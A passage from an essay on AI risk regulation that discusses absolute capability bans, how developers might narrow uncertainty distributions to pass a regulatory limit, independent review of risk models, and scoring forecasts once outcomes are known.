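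A verbal description of a risk is enough when the decision doesn't depend on a probability. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, that treats some risks as intolerable however unlikely they are. A government could similarly forbid releasing any model that gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent. The regulator would need a reliable test for that capability. Debating whether the annual risk was 0.1% or 1% would only delay the decision.

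Such rules don't measure how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues make this criticism of the capability thresholds that AI developers now use. A developer might add three safeguards and call the remaining risk "low", but no reader could tell whether the third had made any difference.

### Would a common format be misused?

A standard table could make a weak estimate look as reliable as one from a reactor study. Readers may remember "0.044" and forget "low confidence", as many readers of WASH-1400 overlooked its uncertainties. Developers can reduce this danger, though not eliminate it, by rounding the headline number and putting the confidence grade in the same sentence, for example "about 0.04 a year (low confidence)".

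Developers could also narrow their distributions to meet a regulatory limit. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.03 on the mean. Model M, with a mean of 0.044 and an error factor of 8, would fail. If the analysts kept the median and reduced the error factor to 4, the mean would fall to 0.029 and the model would pass. With so little data on extreme attacks, nobody could prove that the narrower distribution was wrong.

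Independent review is the best defence against this. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling depends partly on independent evaluation and on institutions that can keep the models up to date. A reviewer could ask why the analysts chose an error factor of 4, repeat the calculation with 8, and publish both means. The regulator would then know that the decision depended on the tail, even if the reviewer couldn't say which tail was right.

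Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known helps with a different problem, overconfidence among honest forecasters. The panel predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure will be available long before 2030, but the scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so nobody will know until then which prediction to score. Forecasts without such conditions are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes one on a coding benchmark, made when the best four AI models had each solved only one of 15 hard problems.

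A developer could still give honest intervals for questions that someone will soon score and a trimmed one for the catastrophe. Scoring the risk model's own inputs would make this harder. If the catastrophe estimate for Model M depends on criminal groups making 50 to 500 attempts a year, and security firms later count 2,000, the developer has to revise that estimate as well.
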